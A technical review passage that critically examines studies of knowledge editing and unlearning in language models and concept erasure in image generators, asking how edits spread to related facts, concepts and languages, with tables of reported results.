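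Edits usually changed the model's answer even when they failed. In a sample of failed answers, at least 68% were new errors or evasions rather than the original answer. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, outperformed ROME by an average of 29 points for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

Editing one fact often fails to update related facts that should change with it, and reversed facts show why. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. The first uses the key for the Space Needle and the second uses the key for Seattle, so editing one affects the other only to the extent that the two keys overlap.

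*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured how much of an edit to a fact carries over to the reversed question in models that fill in missing words in any order, instead of from left to right. The share was only about 0.08. LLaDA-8B's accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 42.0% when the edit also wrote the reverse association, and to 63.2% when it covered more variation in wording. This weak transfer doesn't show that interference is asymmetric, because an edit to the reversed fact might affect the original just as weakly.

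Rewording a question can also weaken the effect of an edit. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) compared the subject's key in an original prompt with its key in a rephrased one. The average cosine similarity between the two keys fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. An edit in a later layer is therefore less likely to carry over to other wordings.

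### Has preservation improved?

Single edits with ROME looked fairly precise by the standards of 2022. Meng and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J and tested it on other subjects that shared the fact's original answer. For example, after editing Pierre Curie's field, they asked about other physicists. The model preferred the correct answer to the new one on 83.0% of these questions before editing and 78.9% afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced the figure to 10.3%.

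Park and colleagues used a harder test, with 1,000 edits in batches of 100. They counted a neighbouring fact as preserved only if the model still generated the correct answer, and included only facts the model knew before editing. Their method, SUIT, removes from each key the features that many subjects share. It also limits the change it writes to two directions, one associated with the old answer and one with the new.

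| Model | MEMIT, % preserved | AlphaEdit, % preserved | SUIT, % preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 28.2 | 31.0 | 74.2 |
| GPT-J | 35.8 | 49.0 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2 | 43.4 | 72.3 |

These figures depend heavily on the test. When Park and colleagues instead checked only whether the correct answer was more likely than the newly written one, MEMIT scored 71.1% on LLaMA3. An edited model can therefore pass this older test on many questions that it no longer answers correctly.

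They also ran 100 single edits from the popular-subject part of RippleEdits.

| Category | MEMIT, % correct | AlphaEdit, % correct | SUIT, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 18.8 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| Compositionality I | 25.6 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| Compositionality II | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Subject aliasing | 13.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Preservation | 7.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Relation specificity | 22.0 | 59.7 | 50.0 |

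AlphaEdit preserved far more than MEMIT but was hardly better at logical generalisation. The gap in preservation may overstate the progress. MEMIT scored only 13.1% on aliases here, whereas every method in the 2023 tests scored at least 86.8%, which suggests a more basic problem with MEMIT's edits in this test. The ten-point difference between AlphaEdit and SUIT on relation specificity could be noise, since there were only 100 edits.

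Experiments with SUIT also provide evidence that overlapping keys cause unwanted spread. On questions about neighbouring subjects, features common to many subjects accounted for 68% of the change from MEMIT and 81% of the change from AlphaEdit, but only 2% of the change from SUIT. When Park and colleagues applied only SUIT's restriction on keys, preservation on LLaMA3 rose from AlphaEdit's 31.0% to 74.7%. Success on rephrased versions of the edited fact fell from 88.7% to 77.9%, so the restriction also blocked some wanted spread. Adding the restriction on the written change raised that figure to 90.3%, with almost no loss of preservation.

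### What accompanies wanted and unwanted spread?

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, applied five editing methods to GPT-J, changing one fact at a time, and tested how each edit affected related facts. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did so correctly, while 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

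AlphaEdit had the highest rate of unwanted change, at 71.2%, compared with 65.9% for both ROME and MEMIT. This conflicts with Park and colleagues' finding that AlphaEdit preserved neighbouring facts better. The two studies used different sets of neighbouring facts, and AlphaEdit's projection protects a general collection of keys that may not include the edited fact's closest neighbours. Wanted and unwanted change didn't always rise together. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to identify related facts, had the highest rate of wanted change (68.2%) and the lowest rate of unwanted change (54.5%).

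Huang and colleagues then measured three features of each neighbourhood before editing and divided the edits into thirds by each feature.

| Feature | Wanted spread | Unwanted spread |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the neighbours' keys to the edited key | Highest at moderate closeness, and sometimes lower when keys were very close | Higher when keys were closer |
| Co-movement from pretraining | Higher with more co-movement, for most methods | Weaker relationship |
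| Density of the facts to preserve | No comparable gain | Higher in denser neighbourhoods |

They measured how close two facts were by the angle between their keys, and how much the facts changed together by the similarity of their gradients, which other researchers use to predict damage. Very close keys may reduce how well an edit carries over to related facts when those facts need different new answers, because a layer can't easily give very different outputs for nearly identical inputs.

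The evidence is correlational, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They compared existing neighbourhoods without varying one feature while holding the others fixed, so something other than density might explain why dense neighbourhoods suffer more damage. Their measure of density also depends on key length. Halving the length of every key in a neighbourhood would quadruple the measured density without changing the angles between the keys.

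Closeness and co-movement, like other similarity measures, are the same from fact A to fact B as from B to A, so they can't explain why editing A would affect B more than editing B would affect A. Density can differ around A and around B, so it could explain an asymmetry, but the study edited only one fact in each neighbourhood and did not test the effect in the other direction.

Huang and colleagues used these patterns to design an editor that penalises large changes, especially at keys close to facts it should preserve. After 839 edits to LLaMA3, it scored 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 55.7% for AlphaEdit. Removing the penalty lowered the score to 56.1%, but it also allowed larger changes at every key, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of closeness. The editor and the methods it was compared with also received a list of related facts to update. Its higher scores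 on wanted spread therefore partly measure how well it wrote those facts, not how far a single edit spreads on its own.

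## Does removing a general concept do more damage than removing a specific one?

The available experiments don't show that removing a general concept does more damage. The hierarchy explanation predicts that removing general knowledge should damage the specific knowledge that depends on it, but not the reverse. But in image generators, erasing a category such as "vehicle" usually leaves cars and buses almost unaffected, while erasing a single object often harms similar objects. The largest test in language models doesn't separate general concepts from specific ones well enough to settle the question.

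### Three kinds of dependence

Knowledge can be general or specific in several ways, and the expected damage differs among them. One is category membership, as with animals and cats. If a model represents a cat as an animal with some extra features, removing "animal" should also damage "cat". But if it represents "animal" as a summary of cats, dogs and other examples, removing "cat" would slightly damage "animal", and removing the word "animal" could leave "cat" intact. Within a category, collateral damage is also hard to separate from the intended effect, because a developer who wants a model to forget all animals wants it to forget cats too.

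The prediction is clearer when one skill is a prerequisite for another. Calculus problems usually require algebra, but most algebra problems don't require calculus. Removing algebra should therefore damage calculus more than removing calculus damages algebra.

Two concepts can also share a component. Cars and bicycles both have wheels, so damaging a model's representation of wheels should harm its knowledge of both. Removing the concept of cars should leave wheels and bicycles intact, unless the method works by damaging the representation of wheels. In that case, removing cars also harms bicycles, although neither concept is more general than the other.

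### Edits at three levels

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, tried to measure how changes spread through a hierarchy of knowledge. They used 13 language models of 1 to 123 billion parameters and covered biology, economics, history and physics. In each subject they edited or unlearned knowledge at the root, intermediate or leaf level, using 1 to 10,000 training examples. They edited mainly with AlphaEdit and unlearned mainly with ReLearn, which trains the model to give a replacement answer.

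These levels are types of question about a single fact, not general and specific facts. In biology, the fact is the discovery of the DNA double helix in 1953. A root question asks what the double helix is, an intermediate question asks how it changed molecular biology, and a leaf question asks how it influenced research in genetics. The classification is also inconsistent, because the year of the discovery appears among the root questions in one list but is the leaf-level fact in the instructions for generating questions. Editing at the root is therefore not the same as editing a general concept that the leaves depend on.

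Luo and colleagues define two measures of spread over a set $Q$ of related questions. The collateral change ratio (CCR) is the average distance $d$ between the model's predictions before and after the intervention. Residual retention (RR) is the share of questions on which its answer stays the same:

$$\text{CCR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}d\left(p_{\text{after}}(x),\,p_{\text{before}}(x)\right),\qquad \text{RR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}\mathbf{1}\left[y_{\text{after}}(x)=y_{\text{before}}(x)\right].$$

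A high CCR after editing indicates over-spreading, and a high RR after unlearning indicates under-spreading. In practice, the reported scores use accuracy on multi-hop questions instead of these measures. The over-spreading score is 1 minus this accuracy, and the under-spreading score is the accuracy itself. Neither score compares the model with its earlier state. A model that answered 30% of the questions correctly both before and after an edit would still have an over-spreading score of 70%.

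In a GPT-4o evaluation of the models' open-ended answers, the rate of over-spreading was 35% for editing and 15% for unlearning. The rate of under-forgetting, where the old knowledge remained, was 20% for editing and 35% for unlearning. These rates suggest that edits spread further than unlearning, but they combine all three levels of the hierarchy, so they don't show whether the damage spread up or down. The difference may also reflect how strongly each method was applied. In QwQ-32B, unlearning with 1,000 examples gave the same scores on the treated subjects as unlearning with one example, at every level.

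The paper contradicts itself about where in the hierarchy editing over-spreads most, which is at higher nodes according to the introduction but at lower levels according to the results section. The accuracy tables can't resolve this, because they give each intervention one score for the whole subject instead of separate scores for root, intermediate and leaf questions.

The tables do show whether editing at one level damaged unrelated knowledge more than editing at another. The next table summarises the results of editing nine models with 100 examples. It leaves out the two Mistral and two Gemma models because almost all their editing scores are identical to their unlearning scores, which suggests an error. A collapse means accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

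| Level edited | Average accuracy on the edited subject, % | Collapses on unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 22.7 | 5 of 36 edits |
| Intermediate | 23.6 | 7 of 36 edits |
| Leaf | 19.6 | 8 of 36 edits |

Collapses were slightly more common after leaf edits, the opposite of what the hierarchy explanation predicts. All the collapses occurred in Llama models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. The difference was largest in the smallest model, where, with 1,000 examples, leaf edits caused a collapse in all four subjects and root edits in only one. The numbers are too small to establish that leaf edits are more harmful in general, but they don't support the idea that root edits are.

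The averages also conflict with the paper's claim that leaf edits can reach near-perfect accuracy. The highest leaf score for any of the 13 models was 83%, for Mistral-Small on economics after one training example, and that score fell to 4% with ten examples.

In a further experiment, with gradient ascent, accuracy averaged over all four subjects and five training sizes was 19.8% after root-level unlearning and 19.6% after leaf-level unlearning. Luo and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that root-level deletions have stronger downward effects. In biology, however, the scores were identical at all three levels with 1, 10 and 100 examples. With 1,000 examples, accuracy was 29.2% after root-level unlearning and 16.7% after leaf-level unlearning. With 10,000, the order reversed, to 16.7% and 25.0%. The scores move in steps of 4.17 points, which suggests a test of 24 questions.

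Results with another editing method, MEND, give some support to the claim that leaf knowledge is easier to edit. Leaf scores were the highest in 19 of 20 comparisons and exceeded root scores by 7.3 points on average. But intermediate scores were lower than root scores in 17 of the 20, so editing did not become steadily easier further down the hierarchy. Leaf scores were also ahead after a single training example, which could mean that the leaf questions were easier to begin with. These results also don't show how much editing leaf knowledge damages anything else.

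The best-supported finding is therefore a difference between methods. Editing changed related knowledge more often than unlearning did, though this may depend on the test. When Luo and colleagues updated five facts in sequence, the score on the first fact fell from 55.0% to 53.5% with editing, but from 54.2% to 27.2% with unlearning.

### Erasing a category from an image generator

Image generators allow a more direct test, because a classifier can check whether an object appears in a picture. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, grouped 79 everyday objects into 11 categories. They tested six erasure methods by erasing a category such as "vehicle" from Stable Diffusion and then prompting it for members of that category, such as "a car" or "a small red car". The table shows, for six of the 11 categories, how often the classifier still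 recognised the erased category in the images.

| Category erased | Recognised before, % | Recognised after, %, range over six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7 | 91.6 to 95.4 |
| Animal | 92.6 | 89.7 to 94.8 |
| Food | 94.3 | 87.9 to 93.8 |
| Accessory | 91.7 | 75.4 to 81.6 |
| Kitchen | 94.5 | 58.9 to 66.1 |
| Indoor | 86.0 | 57.4 to 62.2 |

In seven of the 11 categories, recognition stayed above 80% with every method, so erasing a general concept doesn't automatically erase the specific ones. The test could miss some damage, since a bus generated from a prompt for a car would still count as a vehicle. But Saha and colleagues' examples include recognisable pizzas after "food" was erased and bicycles after "vehicle" was erased.

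The result may arise because several of these methods change how the image generator responds to the text of a prompt. Such a change affects other prompts only to the extent that the model represents them similarly, much as an edit to a fact acts through the internal key for its subject. "Vehicle" and "car" are different words, so breaking the link between "vehicle" and its images can leave the link for "car" intact. The result is strong evidence that current erasure methods don't automatically damage specific concepts when they remove a general one. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a method removed the visual features that all vehicles share.

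Erasing specific concepts can also damage the general one. Saha and colleagues tried to erase objects such as couches by erasing all their variants, like "red couch" and "large couch". Erasing the variants one at a time removed the object more thoroughly than erasing "couch" alone. However, every variant contained the word "couch", so the procedure also targeted the general concept repeatedly.

Removing a specific concept also damaged other, equally specific ones. After "blue couch" was erased, the model failed to produce a blue chair under every method Saha and colleagues illustrate. Across the benchmark, accuracy on concepts the model should have kept fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, depending on the method, and it fell further for concepts closer to the erased one.

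### Cats, kittens and tigers

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) measured similar damage with EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts. In one test, the researchers erased "cat" from Stable Diffusion with five methods, then prompted the model for domestic cats, wild cats and unrelated objects. The table gives the percentage of images that a classifier matched to the prompt.

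| Prompt | Before | After, average of five methods | After, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100 | 18 | 5 to 47 |
| Kitten | 100 | 44 | 2 to 87 |
| Tabby | 99 | 27 | 5 to 56 |
| British shorthair | 90 | 41 | 14 to 64 |
| Lynx | 94 | 60 | 12 to 75 |
| Tiger | 100 | 79 | 27 to 99 |
| Panther | 84 | 49 | 15 to 77 |
| House or hot-air balloon | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Domestic cats lost more than wild cats, which fits the idea that damage spreads from a category to its members. But kittens and tabbies also look more like typical cats than tigers do, so similarity would also explain this pattern. Amara and colleagues treat kittens, tabbies and British shorthairs as other names for the target, so they count those losses as successful erasure rather than collateral damage.

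Removing the concept "cat" did not always damage specific kinds of cat either. One method, AdvUnlearn, reduced accuracy on cats to 19% but left kittens at 87%. Adding tigers and panthers to the retain set reduced the damage to related animals, but cats gradually reappeared as the set grew.

Amara and colleagues didn't test how erasing the concept of kittens, lynxes or tigers affects the concept of cats, so their results can't show whether interference was asymmetric. Their group of "subset-superset" concepts can't show this either, because most of its pairs are siblings, such as crocodiles and alligators.

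Goldfish and guppies are another sibling pair in this group. Erasing "goldfish" lowered accuracy on guppies from 65% to between 15% and 39%, while accuracy on clownfish started at 100% and stayed at 95% or more with four of the five methods. The uneven damage may have a different cause here, since the model drew guppies less reliably than clownfish before the erasure.

### Asymmetry without a hierarchy

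Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found stronger evidence that poorly learned concepts are fragile. They built a set of 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. After erasing one concept $i$, they generated 500 images of each concept $j$ and calculated

$$\Delta(i,j)=G_0(j)-G_i(j),$$

where $G_0(j)$ and $G_i(j)$ are the shares of images in which a classifier listed $j$ among its five best guesses, before and after the erasure. These values form an interference matrix for the image generator.

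Strong effects were mostly limited to related concepts. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, harmed the other dogs but had little effect on most vehicles and buildings. Erasing one concept also often affected a second concept more or less than erasing the second affected the first. The concepts within each group are siblings, such as a garbage truck and a fire engine, so a difference between a parent and its child can't explain this asymmetry.

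Oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells) were exceptions to the local pattern. Erasing any concept harmed them, even Taylor Swift or Van Gogh. The original model drew oboes and bell cotes correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most of the other concepts. In a later version of Stable Diffusion, the two fragile concepts were bell cotes and projectors.

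General fragility could therefore explain part of the asymmetry. Erasing saxophones may harm oboes more than erasing oboes harms saxophones because almost any change to the model harms oboes. Some of the smaller differences could also be noise. With 500 images, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 2 points, and comparing two directions combines the errors from several such scores.

The direction of the damage may also depend on what replaces the erased concept. Many erasure methods train the model to respond to the erased concept as if the prompt had named something else. Bui and colleagues found that replacing "English springer" with the more general concept "dog" damaged the model's handling of other breeds, while replacing it with a similar breed, such as the Clumber spaniel, caused less damage.

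They then developed a method that chooses replacements automatically. In tests that erased five classes of object and kept five others, the model drew the retained classes correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 97.6% before erasure. With five earlier methods, the figure was between 49.5% and 79.9%. A comparison of A→B with B→A therefore has to use equally suitable replacements in both directions, or a difference between the replacements could be mistaken for a difference between the concepts.

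### Removing a whole but not its parts

A specific concept may be easy to remove without damage because the removal leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, illustrate this with a small system of concepts. Its basic units, which they call axioms, are ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. They call the concepts built from these units theorems:

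- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

Deleting the concept "tiger" from a model leaves "cat", "big" and "striped" in place. A user can then define a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again without further training. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". To prevent it, a developer would have to delete the component concepts as well, but deleting "big" and "striped" would also damage the model's knowledge of zebras.

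Shumailov and colleagues apply the same logic to dangerous knowledge. A model that had never seen the word "bomb" might still work out how to make one if a user described the required properties and the model had learned enough chemistry. Even exact unlearning, which means retraining without the forget set, would not prevent this, because the model would still learn the chemistry. They conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and responses.

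In this system, removing a concept damages the concepts that contain it, but not the concepts it contains. Removing "striped" harms "tiger" and "zebra", while removing "tiger" leaves "striped" intact. But this comparison depends on how one measures the amount removed. After "tiger" is deleted, the model no longer recognises the word, yet it can reason about tigers almost as well as before once it reads a definition. A removal that causes no collateral damage may therefore have removed very little.

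The argument is conceptual and isn't backed by measurements. It assumes that a method can delete a whole concept cleanly. The image experiments show that current methods often can't, since erasing the concept of cats also damaged the concepts of lynxes and panthers. The argument also assumes that the model can reason well enough to use the definition, which may not be true for complicated tasks.

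### How much asymmetry does hierarchy explain?

None of the asymmetry measured in these experiments can be confidently attributed to hierarchy. Bui et al. measured effects in both directions, but between sibling concepts. Saha et al. and Amara et al. used some categories and their members, but did not publish matched comparisons of the two directions.

Some asymmetries may still arise because one skill is a prerequisite for another. In Siboni and Rostami's transfer map, training on definitions helped with multi-hop questions but not the reverse, perhaps because combining facts requires knowing the terms involved. But the largest asymmetry on Qwen3-32B was between multi-hop questions and causal explanations, and neither is an obvious prerequisite for the other. These were also effects of adding training data, which may differ from the effects of removing a skill.

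A direct test could remove algebra and calculus from separate copies of a model, each at several strengths, and compare how much each removal damages the other subject at equal strength. It would need some calculus questions that require almost no algebra, such as recognising from a graph where a function is increasing. Otherwise, losing algebra would lower the calculus score even if the model's knowledge of calculus were intact. The test would also need to remove other mathematical subjects, such as geometry, to check whether calculus is more fragile than algebra after any intervention.

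## Is knowledge with more training data better protected?

Knowledge that appears often in training data is harder to remove on purpose, but there is little evidence that it is better protected when developers change something else. Frequency could explain asymmetric interference in two ways. Removing a common fact may take a stronger intervention, which would damage more of the knowledge around it. A common fact may also withstand interventions aimed at other facts. In the additive model of general effects, the first would raise the damage caused by removing a fact, and the second would lower the damage the fact suffers. Most experiments measure only how hard the fact is to remove.

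### Removing frequent facts on purpose

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained GPT-2 models of 20 to 210 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. Biographies of one sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the rest, in varied wording. By the end of training, the models completed nearly all the biographies correctly and scored about 80% on new questions about people in both groups.

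The researchers then used gradient ascent to remove the answers to questions about one group, while training on questions about other people to limit the damage. In the 20-million-parameter model, removing answers about people's employers reduced accuracy on questions to below 20% for both groups. But when the model had to complete a biography, it kept about 20 points more accuracy on people who appeared more often in the training data. The pattern held at all four model sizes, and with SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model.

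With refusal training, however, frequency made no difference because the method removed almost nothing from either group. Models trained to answer "I don't know" still completed at least 98% of the biographies correctly in both groups. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models simply memorised a response they had never seen before.

The second experiment used real facts and OLMo-7B, a model with public training data. Krishnan and colleagues counted how often both halves of a fact appeared within 200 tokens of each other in that data. Aruba and its capital, Oranjestad, did so about 44,000 times, and China and Beijing 28 million times. The median count was higher for frequent facts than for rare ones, by a factor of 172 for book authors, 357 for capitals and 823 for a mixed set of questions. "Rare" and "frequent" are relative to each kind of fact, so a "rare" capital such as Oranjestad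 has a higher count than most of the "frequent" book authors.

For the same loss of general ability, frequent facts lost less accuracy on reworded questions than rare facts did. Even when their accuracy fell as far, the model still identified the correct answers as true. Removing a frequent fact as thoroughly as a rare one would therefore probably reduce general ability more. This could make common→rare interference stronger than rare→common interference, but the extra damage would affect other knowledge and abilities in general, not rare facts in particular.

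### Frequent facts as bystanders

Neither experiment varied how often the untargeted knowledge appeared in the training data. In the biographies, all the people used to measure collateral damage belonged to the infrequent group. A researcher could use the same models to test whether more frequent knowledge is better protected, by removing facts about a third group and comparing the losses for frequent and infrequent people. Removing facts about each of those two groups in turn and testing the other would show whether the interference between them is asymmetric.

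Fine-tuning can quickly erase facts that nobody targeted. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a model that learned about one set of invented people and was then fine-tuned on new ones. Its knowledge of the first set collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the second. The collapse was worse with more new people, and mixing in data about the old ones reduced it. A version of the model with no attention layers behaved similarly, which suggests that the damage came mainly from changes to the feed-forward memories. However, the results are averaged over all the old facts, so they don't show whether the common ones survived better.

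Repetition alone did not improve retention in *Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023), which taught models with no pretraining one type of fact at a time and went through the types repeatedly. Accuracy on each type peaked just after training on it, then fell to a level that depended on how closely the type was related to the most recent one. Unlike these facts, frequent facts in ordinary pretraining keep recurring among all the others, much as they would under replay, but they lose that advantage when pretraining ends.

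The closest evidence that more training data protects knowledge comes from image generators, where concepts that the original model drew poorly got worse after almost any erasure. But a model can draw a concept poorly for reasons other than a lack of training examples.

### Forgetting in one of ten languages

Languages provide a second test, because multilingual models have seen far more text in some than in others. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, into ten languages and fine-tuned Aya-Expanse-8B on all of them. They then used unlearning to remove two of the invented authors in one language at a time and tested the model in all ten. Every fact had the same number of fine-tuning examples in each language, so the languages differed mainly in how much of each the model had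 learned beforehand.

The table shows how much of the correct answers' probability the model lost in the second language after unlearning in the first. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, and GradDiff-KL adds a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs.

| A and B | Direction | GradDiff, % lost | GradDiff-KL, % lost | NPO, % lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
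| English and French | A→B | 75 | 86 | 29 |
| | B→A | 67 | 88 | 28 |
| Farsi and Arabic | A→B | 55 | 69 | 13 |
| | B→A | 42 | 55 | 10 |
| English and Russian | A→B | 50 | 61 | 16 |
| | B→A | 54 | 81 | 15 |

Over the whole set of facts that Farashah and colleagues removed, unlearning in French harms English almost as much as unlearning in English harms French, and which effect is stronger depends on the method. They describe French unlearning as the more harmful of the two, but their example is a single question about an author's literary prize.

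Farsi and Arabic are a better example of asymmetry, since unlearning in Farsi affected Arabic more than the reverse with all three methods. But with GradDiff-KL, unlearning in Arabic also lowered the probability of the correct answers in Farsi from 0.91 to 0.41, which is too large a drop to call marginal, as the paper does. The frequency explanation also predicts the opposite asymmetry, because Arabic has more training data than Farsi.

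Across all 45 pairs of languages, interference was mostly symmetric. The matrix of losses correlates with its transpose at about 0.92 for GradDiff and 0.80 for GradDiff-KL, compared with about 0.3 for the transfer map of question types. English was not especially well protected. With GradDiff-KL, English lost more from unlearning in each of the other nine languages than that language lost from unlearning in English. The same was true of five languages with GradDiff, while with NPO the direction reversed for most of the nine. GradDiff and GradDiff-KL drove the probability in the unlearned language almost to zero, which makes it hard to tell whether the amount of unlearning was equal across languages.

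A developer would usually want the removed facts to disappear in every language, so these losses are not collateral damage, and the facts about the other 198 authors are a better test of protection. The next table shows the average loss of those facts in each language when GradDiff removed facts in one of the other nine. The last column shows the average rise in perplexity on ordinary text across all ten languages after unlearning in the named language. Class 5 languages have the most data available, but the classes don't measure how much text in each language Aya was trained on.

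| Language | Data class | Probability lost on retained facts, % | Perplexity rise it caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 7 | 0.55 |
| French | 5 | 7 | 1.02 |
| Arabic | 5 | 9 | 1.14 |
| Japanese | 5 | 11 | 1.19 |
| Russian | 4 | 9 | 0.73 |
| Farsi | 4 | 10 | 1.44 |
| Korean | 4 | 11 | 0.88 |
| Hindi | 3 | 6 | 1.25 |
| Hebrew | 3 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Indonesian | 3 | 9 | 0.82 |

Facts in English survived unlearning in other languages well, but facts in Hindi survived slightly better, and facts in Japanese were among the worst affected. The amount of training data in a language therefore didn't predict how well facts in that language survived unlearning in another.

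The amount of training data in a language also doesn't predict how much damage unlearning in that language caused. The average rise in perplexity was 0.98 for class 5, 1.02 for class 4 and 0.98 for class 3. Farashah and colleagues conclude from the perplexity figures that unlearning in languages with less data is more disruptive. The contrast between English and Farsi fits this conclusion, but Farsi's figure includes a rise of 2.57 on Farsi text itself.

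Grammatical similarity was a better predictor of how far forgetting spread. The syntactic distance between two languages correlated with the probability that remained at 0.35 to 0.40, depending on the method. The correlation was 0.22 to 0.30 for differences in sound inventories and 0.12 to 0.17 for other phonological differences. Even syntax accounts for only 12% to 16% of the variation. Like other measures of similarity, it also can't explain the direction of an asymmetry.

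### Do languages that learn together also unlearn together?

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, extended the test to 174 combinations of language and script. They fine-tuned three models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on invented facts in one of 27 languages at a time, then unlearned the facts in the same language. To control the amount of unlearning, they stopped once it had removed about 95% of the probability the facts had gained in that language, relative to a model that had never seen them.

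The table uses the same scale, where 100% is the level of a model that never saw the facts. In the tests in the last three columns, both the question and the answer are in another language.

| Method | Removed in treated language, % | Removed in other languages, % | Other languages with at least 90% removed, % | Left in the worst language, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 81.8 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
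| GradDiff | 99.7 | 110.5 | 71.1 | 26.2 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 63.5 | 18.0 | 75.4 |

GradDiff averaged more than 100% because it often pushed the answers below the level of a model that had never learned them. The other two methods left much of the knowledge accessible in most languages.

Languages that gained the most from fine-tuning in another language also tended to lose the most from unlearning in that language. The rank correlation between gain and loss was 0.86 to 0.99 when Skow and colleagues translated only the question, and 0.35 to 0.90 when they translated the answer too. These figures overstate the relationship, as Skow and colleagues acknowledge. Gain is the fine-tuned score minus the original score, and loss is the fine-tuned score minus the score after unlearning, so a language with a high fine-tuned score will tend to rank high on both. A language with a large gain can also have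 a large loss and still keep part of the gain.

After unlearning, the facts sometimes remained most accessible in languages with plenty of training data. Skow and colleagues identified the language in which each of 70 fine-tuned models kept the most access to the facts. With RMU, it was Russian for 27 models, English for 10 and simplified Chinese for 4. With SimNPO, the results were more varied, and the most common language was Kannada, with only 5 models. The test excluded languages in which a model had never learned the facts well, so fewer low-resource languages could appear in these results.

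English was usually the most effective language to unlearn in. Skow and colleagues trained each model on three sets of six languages and then unlearned the facts in one language of each set. Unlearning in English reduced access to the facts in the other five languages the most in eight of the nine combinations of model and set. In a set of mostly low-resource languages, unlearning in English removed 25% of the Aya model's access in the other languages, while unlearning in Nepali removed 8%. The doses were similar, so this difference supports the idea that changing common knowledge has wider effects. But Japanese, which also has a lot of data, was the least effective language for all three models in the set that contained it. English may have had another advantage, because the facts were originally written in it.

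After unlearning in English alone, the models still revealed all the details of a removed fact in 55% of their answers across the six languages. Unlearning in all six reduced this to 14%, but the share of gibberish answers rose from 3% to 17%. Forgetting could fail to transfer even between two scripts for the same language. In one example, unlearning with Hindi questions in Roman letters reduced the probability of the correct answer from 0.54 to almost zero for a question in that script, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 for the same question in the native script. Transfer in the other direction was also weak.

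### What else differs between common and rare facts

Common facts usually have more connections to other facts. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish three kinds of popularity: how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, how many links the subject has in the Wikidata knowledge graph, and how many two-step paths join it to the original answer. They edited facts in Llama 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT. Edits to popular facts still worked on the original prompt, but were less likely to work when someone rephrased it.

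| Measure of popularity | ROME, drop on rephrased prompts | MEMIT, drop on rephrased prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | 14 points | 11 points |
| Number of links | 21 points | 13 points |
| Paths between subject and answer | 9 points | 7 points |

The drops are relative to each method's average. They were largest for the best-connected subjects, so connections may matter more than frequency. But subjects with many links also tend to have many page views, and Ma and colleagues analysed each measure separately. Page views also only approximate how often a subject appeared in the training data.

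Frequent and rare facts also differ in how well the model knows them to begin with. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) shows that a model answers a question more accurately when its training data contains more documents about the fact. Some editing tests may therefore change facts that the model hardly knew. Llama 2 7B recalled only 57% of the original facts in the CounterFact benchmark, even with worked examples in the prompt. Krishnan and colleagues reduced this problem by training until both groups had similar accuracy. But scores near the maximum don't show how firmly a model has learned a fact, and frequent facts may be harder to remove because the model has learned them more firmly.

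Memorisation seems at first to contradict the frequency results. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, scored each image in a classifier's training data by

$$\text{mem}(i)=P(\text{correct on }i\mid\text{trained with }i)-P(\text{correct on }i\mid\text{trained without }i).$$

A high memorisation score usually means that an image is unusual and that the model could not classify it from other examples. Here, the 3,000 most memorised images were harder to unlearn than the 3,000 least memorised with most methods. Two methods that train on false labels showed the opposite pattern.

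The contradiction comes mostly from a difference in goals. Zhao and colleagues wanted the model to behave as if it had never seen the images. A model retrained without a typical picture of a cat would still recognise the cat, so unlearning that picture should change almost nothing. The false-label methods did badly on such images because they made the model misclassify them. Krishnan and colleagues wanted the model to lose a fact, such as an invented person's employer, that can't be inferred from other biographies. Repeating the biography ten times lowers each copy's memorisation score, because nine copies remain when one is removed, but a model trained without any of the ten still couldn't infer the employer.

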